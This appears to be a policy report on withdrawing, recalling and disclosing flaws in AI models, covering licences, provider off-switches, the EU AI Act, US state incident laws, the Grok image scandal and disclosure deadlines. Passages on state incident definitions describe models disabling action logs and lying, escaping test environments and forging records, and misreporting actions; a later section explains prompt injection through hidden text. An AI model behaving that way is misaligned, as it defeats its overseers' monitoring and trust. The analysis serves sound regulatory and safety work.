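Some developers don't attach such terms. The developers of LLM-jp-4, a family of open models, chose a standard licence without restrictions on use, arguing in the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) that people who intend to misuse a model may ignore its licence, while responsible users bear the burden. But restrictions can influence large companies. Xu and colleagues also point out that they measured only what the public can see; a legal duty may still apply when the label is missing.

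Their work may be more useful for tracing flaws than for enforcing licences. A safety warning on the original model's page, like a licence, only reaches users of derivatives if somebody passes it on. On a sample of repositories, the researchers' method found about 94% of the links that an AI judge found in the public evidence. Hugging Face could use something similar to put a warning on the pages of known derivatives. This would miss models whose makers hide where they came from, but most users of a faulty medical or legal model have no reason to avoid the warning.

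### What off-switches do companies offer?

A company such as Together AI, which runs open-weight models for paying customers, has much more control than a download site. It can filter requests, refuse to offer a dangerous derivative, and close the account of a customer who uses a model to attack a hospital.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines the controls that Amazon Bedrock, Google Vertex AI, Anthropic and OpenAI offer while models are running. All four can identify the account behind a request, but this does not verify the customer's legal identity. Anthropic collects identity documents in some circumstances. Google requires customers to complete a special consent process before using certain advanced models, including Claude Mythos.

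One of the 20 controls in the study is an off-switch. Ansari defines a complete off-switch as the ability to slow a customer's access after signs of misuse, suspend a customer, retire a model version with notice, and shut down the whole platform in a catastrophe. Ansari found that all four companies offer only a partial off-switch.

| Company | What its documents provide for |
|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | Retirement of services, with notice to customers and help in moving to a replacement. |
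| Google Vertex AI | Ordinary retirement of services, and special rules for withdrawing access to certain advanced models. |
| Anthropic | Slowing, suspending and finally ending a customer's access, on the decision of its Safeguards Team. |
| OpenAI | Retirement of models after notice by email and on a public page. |

Most of these procedures are for a customer who behaves badly or a model that has become outdated. But a dangerous flaw in a current model affects every customer and may leave no time for months of notice. The companies may have unpublished plans for this. They can act faster than their retirement schedules suggest, since Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for everyone in June 2026, including customers who used it through the big cloud companies. Still, customers can prepare better if they know who may order such a shutdown and what will replace the model.

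Ansari rates the off-switch as ready to use only in the sense that companies already sell the basic technology, and he judges it inadequate against a highly capable opponent who modifies the weights. Controls outside the model, such as an account check, may survive such changes if the model runs on a platform that applies them. Someone who rents an empty server and loads their own copy avoids the filters that come with a ready-made AI service. The company that owns the server could still cut the power if it knew what the customer was doing.

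### Replacing a model inside a business

A business that runs its own copy of a model must replace it if it is flawed, because no supplier can switch it off. On 20 November 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of two House committees, warned that this could become very difficult with Chinese open-weight models. According to the account of their report in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), removing these models could take several years and cost taxpayers billions of dollars if they become established in the American economy.

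The chairmen were thinking of Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese telecoms equipment makers. A House committee warned about them in 2012, but American phone companies kept buying their products, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace the equipment. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that replacing an AI model takes less time, but says it can take months. It also argues that a model's derivatives are much harder to trace than equipment, because people can rename them and put them into other products.

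The companies the committees investigated differ in how much they depend on these models. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen, including one that helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and another that summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash, a food delivery company, has deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system would take six months, but said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had a reason to sound flexible to politicians, but its answer is still more informative than a comparison with phone masts.

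An October 2026 survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees supports an estimate of weeks or months to replace the model in a single system (Marshall, 2026, *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*). Among respondents whose company had replaced the model in a working system during the past year, 70% said it took at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and 36% said it took more than a month. Another 13% said it took almost no effort. Most of these replacements were presumably planned upgrades, in which the old model could keep running until the new one was ready. A company that had to stop using a dangerous model immediately would have to do without it during those weeks.

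Replacing a model can take years rather than months when companies depend on one another. Suppose a bank buys a customer service program from a supplier, and the program uses a model that another company built from a Chinese one. If each of the three companies needs six months to replace and test its part, and can start only when the previous one has finished, the whole process will take 18 months. It will take longer if nobody realises at first that the program contains the model.

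This can easily happen. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a base model from Moonshot. IANS reports that the public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model. The chairmen propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models behind a product and where they came from. Their main concern is dependence on China, but the list would be just as useful if someone found a dangerous flaw in an American model. The bank could check the list on the day of the warning and start planning a replacement, instead of waiting to hear from its supplier.

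## What can regulators require before and after release?

OpenAI chose to roll back GPT-4o, and Microsoft chose to delete WizardLM-2. Governments want legal powers for when a company chooses badly or takes too long. The European Union has given its executive, the European Commission, the power to ask a company to withdraw or recall a model. California, New York and Illinois have passed milder laws, which mostly require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

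### Withdrawal and recall under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, defines recall and withdrawal in *Article 3* (artificialintelligenceact.eu). A recall is any measure that aims to return an AI system to its provider, take it out of service or disable it once deployers have it. The provider is roughly the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, and deployers are those who use it for anything beyond private purposes. A withdrawal is any measure that aims to keep a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. By these definitions, Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 was both a recall and a withdrawal.

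The Commission has the power to act on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. According to AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, it may ask a provider to comply with the Act's basic duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can ask for measures to reduce a risk only if an official evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, meaning one that could spread widely and do great damage in the EU. The article doesn't require this for a recall, only that the request be "necessary and appropriate", as any request must be. But a court would probably expect at least as much evidence for a recall, since it is the harsher measure.

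The Commission's AI Office can talk to the provider before requesting any measures. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats restriction, withdrawal and recall as the most extreme measures. If a provider ignores a request, Article 101 of the Act lets the Commission fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

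The power began to apply on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties it enforces took effect. As of early December, there was no public record of the Commission using it, so nobody yet knows how the Commission would run such a case.

Article 93's powers to restrict a model's supply or recall it are of little use against a danger found before release, because the model is not yet on the market. The Act also largely exempts research, testing and development before that point. A provider's main early duty is to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training will use enough computing power for the Act to presume a systemic risk.

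### What a recall order could mean for downloaded weights

The Commission could ask a company to stop offering an open-weight model in the EU even if the weights are free. The Act's definition of making a model available on the market, which Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* reproduces, covers free supply as long as it happens in the course of a commercial activity.

A recall is harder to interpret because Article 93 covers recalling a model, while the Act defines recall only for an AI system. If the same definition applies, a recall is a measure that aims to end the use of existing copies, whether or not it succeeds. A developer could then comply by deleting its official files, asking Hugging Face and other hosts to delete their copies, writing to everyone who downloaded a gated copy, and publishing a corrected version, even though many copies would keep running.

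The Commission could instead require the developer to achieve results. No developer could obey such an order, so it would in effect be a fine for publishing the weights. The fine would do nothing about the copies already in circulation, though it might make other companies test more carefully before they publish. No court has had to choose between these readings. The first reading seems more sensible, because a developer that faces a fine whatever it does has little reason to spend money on tracing and warning users.

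Article 93 covers only providers. A website that only stores the files is not a provider, and neither are most people who modify a model. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission suggested that someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Stripping the safeguards from GLM-5.3 takes far less than that. National authorities have separate powers over AI systems and could order a faulty product built on the model, such as a clinic's note-taking software, off the market. Those powers would not help with a criminal's private copy.

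### What car recalls can teach

In the United States, a recall does not always require owners to give up the product. A car maker that discovers a safety defect must tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within five working days, notify the owners and fix the defect free of charge. The fix can be a software update, much like a patch to an AI model. In December 2023, for example, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States because Autopilot, its driver assistance system, did too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla sent the cars new software, so the owners did not have to take them anywhere.

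In April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the patch had worked, after crashes involving cars that had received it. One of its concerns was that part of the patch required owners to opt in and let drivers easily reverse it.

The same weakness is much worse with downloaded weights, where the whole remedy is optional. Car makers can also find owners through official registers, and they file regular reports on how many cars they have repaired. No such registers exist for model copies. Criminals may prefer the flawed model, whereas hardly anyone wants a car with bad brakes.

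Still, regulators could borrow parts of the system for accidental flaws. They could require a developer to report the flaw by a deadline, offer a free corrected version, and tell the public how many known users have switched to it. A later inquiry could check whether the correction works, which would be especially useful for hosted models because outsiders can hardly check their fixes now.

### How quickly must developers report harm in Europe?

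The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, sets deadlines for these reports. Each deadline runs from when a company that has signed the code becomes aware of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. The three American state laws require companies to report far fewer of these incidents.

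| Incident | Deadline under the EU code | Would the state laws require a report? |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Only if the harm is catastrophic, or if a loss of control injures someone. |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days | Usually not. Theft of the weights counts if it leads to injury or death. |
| A death | 10 days | Yes, if it results from tampering with or theft of the weights, a loss of control or a catastrophe. |
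| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days | Bodily injury counts on the same terms as death. Other harm has to be catastrophic. |

If the incident is still unresolved, the company sends an update at least every four weeks, and it owes a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The first report can therefore be short and partly wrong. (The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has its own deadlines for flaws in software products.)

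The code also covers problems that have not yet hurt anyone. A signatory must explain to the AI Office why it considers its model's risks acceptable, and must update that explanation when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined it. A new jailbreak or a better way to retrain the model could require an update. Anthropic's policy, by contrast, lets the company wait until its next regular report to address new evidence about a model already on sale.

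### What counts as an incident in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which the laws call frontier models. They define a "critical safety incident" in almost identical words, as the texts in California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* show. Any of four events qualifies:

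- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.

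"Catastrophic" means that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

Under SB 53, if a foreign government stole the weights of the best model in California, the developer would not have to report the theft until somebody got hurt. That is hard to defend, because the authorities can do the most good before the thief uses the model. SB 53's whistleblower section has a slightly wider definition that also covers thefts leading to property damage. The legislature could use that definition for reports too, but developers would still not have to report a theft with no known victim.

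### Deception inside and outside a test

The fourth kind of incident is the closest these laws come to requiring prompt reports of prerelease findings, because it can occur without a victim. Whether a lie must be reported depends on whom the model deceived, what it was trying to get around, and what the staff were doing at the time.

Suppose testers tell an unreleased model to sabotage a program without alerting the monitors, and it succeeds. The developer has no incident to report, however skilful the deception, because the testers designed the exercise to provoke it. OpenAI got results like this from GPT-6 Astra before its launch.

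Now suppose the same model, while doing ordinary coding work for the company's staff, switches off the log of its actions and then tells them the log is still running. If this demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk, the developer has to report it, even if the staff switch the log back on within a minute.

In a third case, which falls between these, a model being tested on how well it writes code breaks out of its test environment and forges a record to hide this from the monitors. Read literally, the exemption does not apply, because the evaluation was not *designed to elicit* deception. This matters because some of the worst behaviour so far has appeared in tests of something else. The break-in at Hugging Face began in a hacking test and is not known to have injured anyone, so only the deception clause could plausibly have made it reportable in California.

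The clause covers only deception of the *developer*. It would not normally apply to a model that deletes a customer's folder and lies to the customer about it. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model misreported its actions, so a fault serious enough to stop a launch can still fall outside the legal definition.

There is a good argument for exempting deception that testers provoke. Testers are supposed to push a model until it misbehaves, and some companies would test less hard if every success led to an urgent report. A lie told on instruction is also weaker evidence of how the model normally behaves. But the exemption gives companies a reason to label more of their work as deception tests, which officials would have trouble checking. A provoked result may also be the earliest warning of a problem. The exemption seems reasonable as long as such findings still reach the authorities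 by a slower route, which the rules on internal use partly provide for large developers.

### What SB 53 requires on internal use

SB 53 puts most of its duties on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used inside the company evades oversight. The framework must also describe how they review those assessments before deciding whether to release a model or "use it extensively internally".

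Large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They send it every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. In New York and Illinois, the state must agree to any schedule other than every three months. The summaries are confidential.

The phrase "any assessment" weakens the requirement, because the state receives summaries only of the assessments a company has made. A company that looks at fewer dangers therefore has less to summarise. The state can fine a large developer that does not follow its own published framework, which gives some protection against this.

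When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. It can do this in a system card. If the developer cancels the launch, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, this requirement does not apply. Californians may therefore learn more about the dangers of a model that its developer considered safe enough to release than about one that it rejected. If staff still use the rejected model, the state, but not the public, may learn about it from the quarterly summary.

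### Deadlines and penalties

California gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after "discovering" it. New York and Illinois give it 72 hours from when it knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. Suppose that on 1 March an engineer finds logs strongly suggesting that a model has deceived the company, and an internal inquiry confirms it on 12 March. The report would be due by 4 March in New York and Illinois. In California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident only on 12 March and had until 27 March.

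All three states require faster action if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The developer then has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

The table compares these laws with the EU's. The states' incident deadlines apply equally to models that their developers have not released.

| Law | Prerelease findings and internal use | Released models | Maximum fines |
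|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Providers notify the Commission of models that will pass the computing threshold. Signatories of the code assess systemic risks before launch. | Signatories report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days. The Commission can ask for restriction, withdrawal or recall. | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | Deception in a test designed to elicit it needs no incident report. Large developers summarise their assessments of internal use, normally every three months. | Developers report incidents within 15 days. Large ones publish risk assessments at launch. | $1 million per violation |
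| New York, RAISE Act | As in California, but the state must agree to any other schedule. | Incident reports are due within 72 hours. Launch duties are as in California. | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | As in New York. Independent auditors also check large developers every year from 2028. | As in New York. | As in New York |

SB 53 is already in force. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to IRMI, an insurance and risk publisher. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that SB 315 takes effect on the same day, but its framework and audit requirements do not apply until 2028. California's first yearly summary of incidents is also due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. It will contain only anonymised totals and similar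 information, so it may show how often developers report incidents but not which models were involved.

The states' fines apply only to large developers, and they are small for companies of that size. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million in the EU, but at most $1 million in California for failing to report an incident. A smaller company that trains a frontier model has the same duty to report but faces no such fine if it fails to.

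None of the three laws explicitly lets officials order a dangerous model off the market. They can do something similar only if the developer's framework firmly commits it to withdraw a model above a certain level of danger. If the developer breaks that commitment, the attorney general can sue. This makes promises more credible, but it also gives companies a reason to make vaguer ones, which are harder to break. Anthropic's framework, for instance, promises only to "strongly consider" a pause.

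The laws are also unclear about modified models. A hobbyist who retrains a published frontier model uses far too little computing power to count as its developer. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), a draft of the Illinois law, stated that the original company was not responsible as developer for a version made by someone unconnected with it, but the final law omits this. The original company must report incidents that concern "its" models, and it is debatable whether these include a stranger's modified copy. Even if they do, the company may never hear of the incident.

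### The Grok image scandal

The case of Grok's image tools shows how regulators act when a hosted model is already causing harm. It also shows that a problem can continue well after a company announces a fix.

xAI gave all users tools to generate and edit images in December 2025, according to the Virginia lawsuit described in AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026). People on X could then post a photo of a real woman or child and ask Grok to undress them. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of images of child sexual abuse at 23,000 or more, citing the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.

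Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans in January. xAI then stopped non-paying users from generating or editing images. This probably reduced the number of images, and it made abusers easier to identify because they had to pay. But the tool remained just as capable for subscribers, and Virginia argues that the change "simply made that generation profitable".

In January X also announced changes meant to stop people from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes. Virginia alleges in its lawsuit that users could still do this through Grok's separate app and website, and that the company was slow to deal with jailbreaks that people traded openly. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that the magazine Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still accessible on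 Grok's website in June, which is consistent with Virginia's claims. The company, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, says it adjusts its protections as abusers change tactics, and it has sued some of the users.

The official investigations have moved much more slowly than the scandal.

| Authority | What it did | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, the British communications regulator | Opened an investigation of X in January 2026. | Published an update in October. |
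| European Commission | Began investigating under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. | No decision by 3 December. |
| Virginia and Oregon | Sued Musk's companies on 23 November under consumer protection laws. | The cases have only just begun. |

Ofcom can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Ofcom (2026) was still reporting on the case nine months after it began. Virginia is asking for $2,500 for each wilful violation, and the total could be large or very small depending on whether the court counts every misleading statement to every consumer as a separate violation.

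Ofcom can also try to have a service blocked, but only through a court. Griffiths (2026), in *Online Safety Act*, a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to a parliamentary committee, explains why this is slow. Ofcom can start the process only while the service is still breaking the law. An interim order is supposed to be quicker, but in practice it requires about as much evidence as a full one. Griffiths suggests a new power to demand temporary action from a company in urgent cases, with safeguards against misuse.

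Temporary orders would suit hosted models well. While investigating, a regulator could order a company to switch off one function, such as editing photos of real people. A mistaken order would do limited harm, because the company could switch the function on again within hours. Blocking the whole of X on suspicion alone would be much harder to justify, since millions of people use it for other things.

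The Commission's case concerns what X should have done beforehand. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to look for risks in their services and reduce them. X has published three annual risk reports, and Vergnolle found that none of them mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk. One classed the spread of child abuse images as a "low risk item". She argues that Grok was either part of X or closely related to it, so X should have assessed it. If she is right, the law already required X to look for this danger before anybody was hurt, and the failure was in compliance and enforcement.

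The incident reporting laws would have added little in America, because fake images can devastate their victims without causing bodily injury in the ordinary sense or a catastrophe as the state laws define it. The EU's code more plausibly covers them, since they may breach laws that protect fundamental rights.

The EU has meanwhile added a ban on "nudification" tools to the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The ban has applied since 2 December 2026 and also covers AI-generated child abuse material. Vergnolle doubts that new rules are the best answer when regulators have yet to enforce the old ones. Her doubt is fair, but unlike a duty to assess risks, a ban applies to supplying the tool, so regulators do not need to wait for large numbers of images to appear or argue about the quality of a risk report. The ban will be hardest to enforce against image models that people have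 already downloaded.

### Government policy on publishing weights

Regulators can do little about copies of an open-weight model once people have downloaded them, so their best opportunity to prevent harm is before the model is published. The American and Chinese governments have mostly encouraged companies to publish these models.

In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, and advised the government to monitor the risks and be ready to act. An export rule from the last days of the Biden administration would have restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published weights. The Trump administration scrapped the rule in May 2025. Two months later, in its AI Action Plan, it called for more American open-weight models, partly so that other countries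 would build on American technology and values.

American politicians, including the two House committee chairmen, have since worried more about the use of Chinese models than about the publication of American ones. The government has been stricter with hosted models, as in its June order about Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A similar order would achieve little against an open-weight model.

China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, also from July 2025, supports open-source AI and the sharing of technology between countries. Chinese regulators have paid more attention to public services. Their 2023 rules on generative AI cover companies that offer it to the public in mainland China, and exempt research and development that isn't offered to the public. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025, recognises that open models can pass their flaws on to other products and help criminals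 build malicious models. But Z.ai presented the delay in releasing GLM-5.3's weights as its own safety decision.

Both governments have commercial and diplomatic reasons to want their country's models used everywhere. If one country restricted publication on its own, it would lose some influence, and its criminals could still download a foreign model. This is a serious argument against acting alone when comparable models are already public. It is much weaker for a model clearly more dangerous than anything available, because the first developer to publish one gives everyone access to its dangerous capabilities.

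## Do software vulnerability deadlines suit flaws in AI models?

Reporting laws mostly concern what a company already knows. But outsiders find many flaws, and they then have to decide whom to tell and when to tell everyone else. People in software security have faced this decision for about 30 years. Their usual practice is *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, in which the finder tells the supplier privately and publishes the flaw after an agreed or fixed period. AI researchers have begun to borrow the practice, but it rests on assumptions that are often false for AI models.

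### What the deadline is for

Suppose a researcher finds that a specially made photo lets a stranger take over a phone. Publishing the flaw at once would let criminals use it before anyone has a fix. But if she keeps it secret, the supplier may never fix it, and a criminal may find it independently. So she describes the attack to the supplier and says when she will publish it. The supplier writes and releases a patch. Once the details are public, other researchers can check that the patch works and look for similar flaws elsewhere.

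The deadline is meant to hurry the supplier. Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for serious flaws in widely used software, says its researchers had previously let suppliers choose the date for over a decade. Many fixes took more than six months and some never came, so the team adopted a 90-day deadline. By July 2025, suppliers had released a patch before publication in 95.5% of its 2,131 cases. These are the team's own figures, and some suppliers might have sped up anyway, but it is hard to see why they would have sped up this much without pressure.

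A second period gives users time to install the patch. Under Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, which applied from 2021 until November 2026, the team published the details 30 days after a patch came out. If the supplier released a patch on day 47, for example, the details became public on day 77. If there was no patch by day 90, the team normally published anyway.

CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates disclosure between researchers and suppliers, publishes vulnerabilities after 45 days even if there is no patch. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* calls this "a pretty tough deadline" for a large organisation and argues that a shorter one wouldn't realistically help.

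AI has since strengthened the case for shorter deadlines. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced new rules for Project Zero on 13 November, and Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) followed three days later. Both argue that if one AI model can find a flaw, an attacker's model may soon find it too, so the flaw is unlikely to stay secret for 90 days.

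| Organisation | Most flaws | Flaws that attackers already exploit |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Probably sooner, decided case by case |
| Project Zero | 90 days, falling to 60 in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028 | 7 days |
| Anthropic, for flaws it finds in other people's software | 90 days. From January 2027, 30 days for the most serious flaws and 45 for the rest | 7 days |

Project Zero also ended the extra 30 days for installation. Attackers can now compare the patched program with the old one and work out the flaw almost immediately, so withholding the details mainly gives users a false sense of security. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports figures from the security company Rapid7 that support this. Anthropic still waits after a patch before sharing full technical details, but is cutting the wait from 45 days to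 30.

Neither organisation moved straight to a 30-day deadline. Suppliers told Project Zero that a sudden change would expose users to unfixed flaws, and that some suppliers might stop trying to meet a deadline they thought impossible. The second concern is important for AI because some flaws in AI models have no known fix.

### What the EU's Cyber Resilience Act adds

These deadlines are voluntary and end in publication. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, adds compulsory deadlines for telling the authorities. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and a full notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or other corrective measure becoming available. For severe security incidents, the first two deadlines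 are the same and the final report is due within a month, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* guidance.

The reports go through a single platform to a national response team and normally to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, at the same time. According to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026), organisations that look after open-source software must also report to the extent that they help develop such products. The authorities can therefore learn of an attack within a day while the technical details stay private.

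The Act covers "products with digital elements", a category that fits a talking toy or a phone app better than a chatbot available only through a website. It also doesn't require urgent reports of flaws that nobody has exploited. If a student found a jailbreak and told the developer, the developer would normally not have to report it urgently, even if the model were part of a product that the Act covers.

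### One flaw in three products

A line of white text on a white background in a document could make the program that opens it email the user's files to a stranger. A word processor might do this because faulty code treats the hidden line as a command, whereas an AI assistant would do it because its model follows the line as an instruction, a problem known as prompt injection.

Suppose a researcher reports this flaw under the old rule of 90 days plus 30, and each supplier has a lasting fix ready on day 60.

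| Day | Word processor | Hosted assistant | Open-weight assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The researcher tells the supplier. | The researcher tells the developer. | The researcher tells the developer. |
| 10 | Programmers find the faulty code. | The developer adds a filter that removes hidden text for every user. | The developer starts to retrain the model. |
| 60 | The supplier releases a patch. | A retrained model replaces the old one on the servers. | The developer publishes corrected weights. |
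| 90 | The details come out. Most copies have updated themselves. | The details come out, although users had nothing to install. | The details come out. Most copies still have the flaw. |

The rule works reasonably well for the word processor. For the hosted assistant, the last 30 days serve no purpose unless some customers have pinned the old version or another host still runs it. A developer that can protect every user in an afternoon also has little need for the first 90 days, except to retrain the model. The researcher could publish on day 60, or even soon after day 10 if the filter works reliably. Publishing earlier would also let other researchers look for ways around the filter.

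Thirty days is far too short for open-weight models. At the update rates in the earlier invented example, 8,600 of 10,000 copies would still have the flaw when the details are published. A longer wait helps up to a point, but some users never update their copies, and other people might discover the flaw during the wait.

Users of this assistant would be better off with a warning that explains how to protect themselves without new weights. For example, a clinic that was told to do so could remove invisible text from documents before the model reads them, starting on day 1.

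If a prompt can make an open-weight model help with an attack on a water plant, no amount of time for users to install a fix before the prompt is published will be enough, because an attacker will keep the old weights. A deadline can still pressure the developer to protect its hosted service and to fix its next open model before releasing it.

### When nobody can fix the flaw

A deadline only works as pressure if the supplier can act in time. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, point out that correcting a flaw in a model may mean retraining it, changing its design or redefining its purpose. Even then, the flaw may return in a later version. Researchers have known for more than a decade that tiny changes to a photo can make an image model misidentify what it shows, and there is still no complete fix.

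Ordinary software has this problem too. In 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two families of flaws in computer processors that could let one program read another's secrets. The flaws came from the design of the chips, so a thorough repair required new chips. Software updates reduced the danger but sometimes slowed computers down. Project Zero, which had helped to find the flaws, extended its deadline to 216 days, one of only ten extensions in 2,103 cases.

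The extension gave makers of processors, operating systems and cloud services time to prepare partial protection. Similarly, when a flaw comes from how a model learned its skills, the developer can filter or restrict the model now and try to remove the cause in the next generation. CERT/CC also allows more time for changes to standards or to the core of an operating system, and Anthropic will negotiate deadlines for software that is hard to update, such as software in critical infrastructure.

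An old open-weight model is more like an abandoned device, such as a home router whose maker stopped supporting it years ago. Nobody will write a patch, so there is no point in waiting for one. Publishing the flaw may help criminals break into old routers, but it also gives families who still use them a reason to replace them. The comparison works only for flaws that endanger the person running the model.

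The Cyber Resilience Act is meant to postpone this situation. A manufacturer must generally support a product for at least five years, or longer if people can reasonably expect to keep using it, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Each security update must stay available for at least ten years. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* adds that the manufacturer must keep reporting exploited flaws after support ends, but no longer has to handle them. A similar reporting rule would be useful for open-weight models. Developers tend to move on to the next model quickly, but a clinic that still runs the old one needs to know if attackers have found a way to make it leak patients' notes.

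The lack of a complete fix is therefore a weak reason for keeping an AI flaw secret indefinitely, but a better one for changing what the supplier has to achieve by the deadline. Silvanovich describes a step in this direction at Project Zero, which used to argue with suppliers about whether they had fixed a flaw because the answer affected the publication date. It now publishes on schedule either way and can describe how users are protected, for instance if the supplier has switched off the affected feature. An AI developer's filter could be described in the same way.

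### One flaw, many suppliers

The hidden text in the example might fool a dozen companies' assistants, and some jailbreaks also work on several companies' models. The usual exchange between one finder and one supplier is not enough in these cases. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *FLARE-AI* that researchers asked them several times where to report flaws affecting more than one developer. The answer was often several places, each with its own form.

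If a researcher reports a flaw to only one developer, other developers' models may stay exposed. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share such reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. A company may not want to reveal its flaws to rivals, or may not be eager to help them.

In software security, the coordinator CERT/CC passes reports to all the suppliers it knows to be affected, and often to some whose products turn out to be unaffected. But every extra recipient can leak the report or ask for more time. Project Zero has seen both leaks and slower patches when suppliers shared its reports in advance, so it generally refuses to share them with third parties.

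The trade-off is worse for AI if open-weight models share the flaw. A researcher can confidentially warn five companies with hosted models, but she can't confidentially warn everyone who runs a copy of an open model, and she'll never publish if she waits for all of them to be safe. She should probably give the hosted services a short common deadline and send the large operators of open models a workaround before the details come out.

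One company can also reveal a shared flaw by fixing it first. This is less likely with hosted models than with downloaded software, because attackers can't compare the old and new weights on a company's servers. But they can notice that a prompt no longer works and try it on other companies' models. Companies that share a deadline therefore also need to agree on a date for making visible changes.

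### Flaws that appear only some of the time

A program with a bug usually fails the same way each time it gets the same input, but AI models are less predictable. An assistant might obey hidden instructions once in 200 attempts, and its developer might try in good faith to reproduce the problem and fail.

If each attempt fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 1 in 200, a tester who makes 100 attempts has a 61% chance of seeing no failures. She would need 598 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A screenshot of a single bad answer is therefore weak evidence of how common the flaw is, and a few dozen good answers are weak evidence that the developer has fixed it.

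It is also unclear what "fixed" should mean. Suppose the developer reduces the attack's success rate from 1 in 200 to 1 in 20,000. If people open a million booby-trapped documents a day, the number of successful attacks falls from 5,000 to 50, but an attacker who can send the document many times will still get through. A deadline that depends on a patch requires a date when the flaw counts as fixed, and there may never be one for this flaw.

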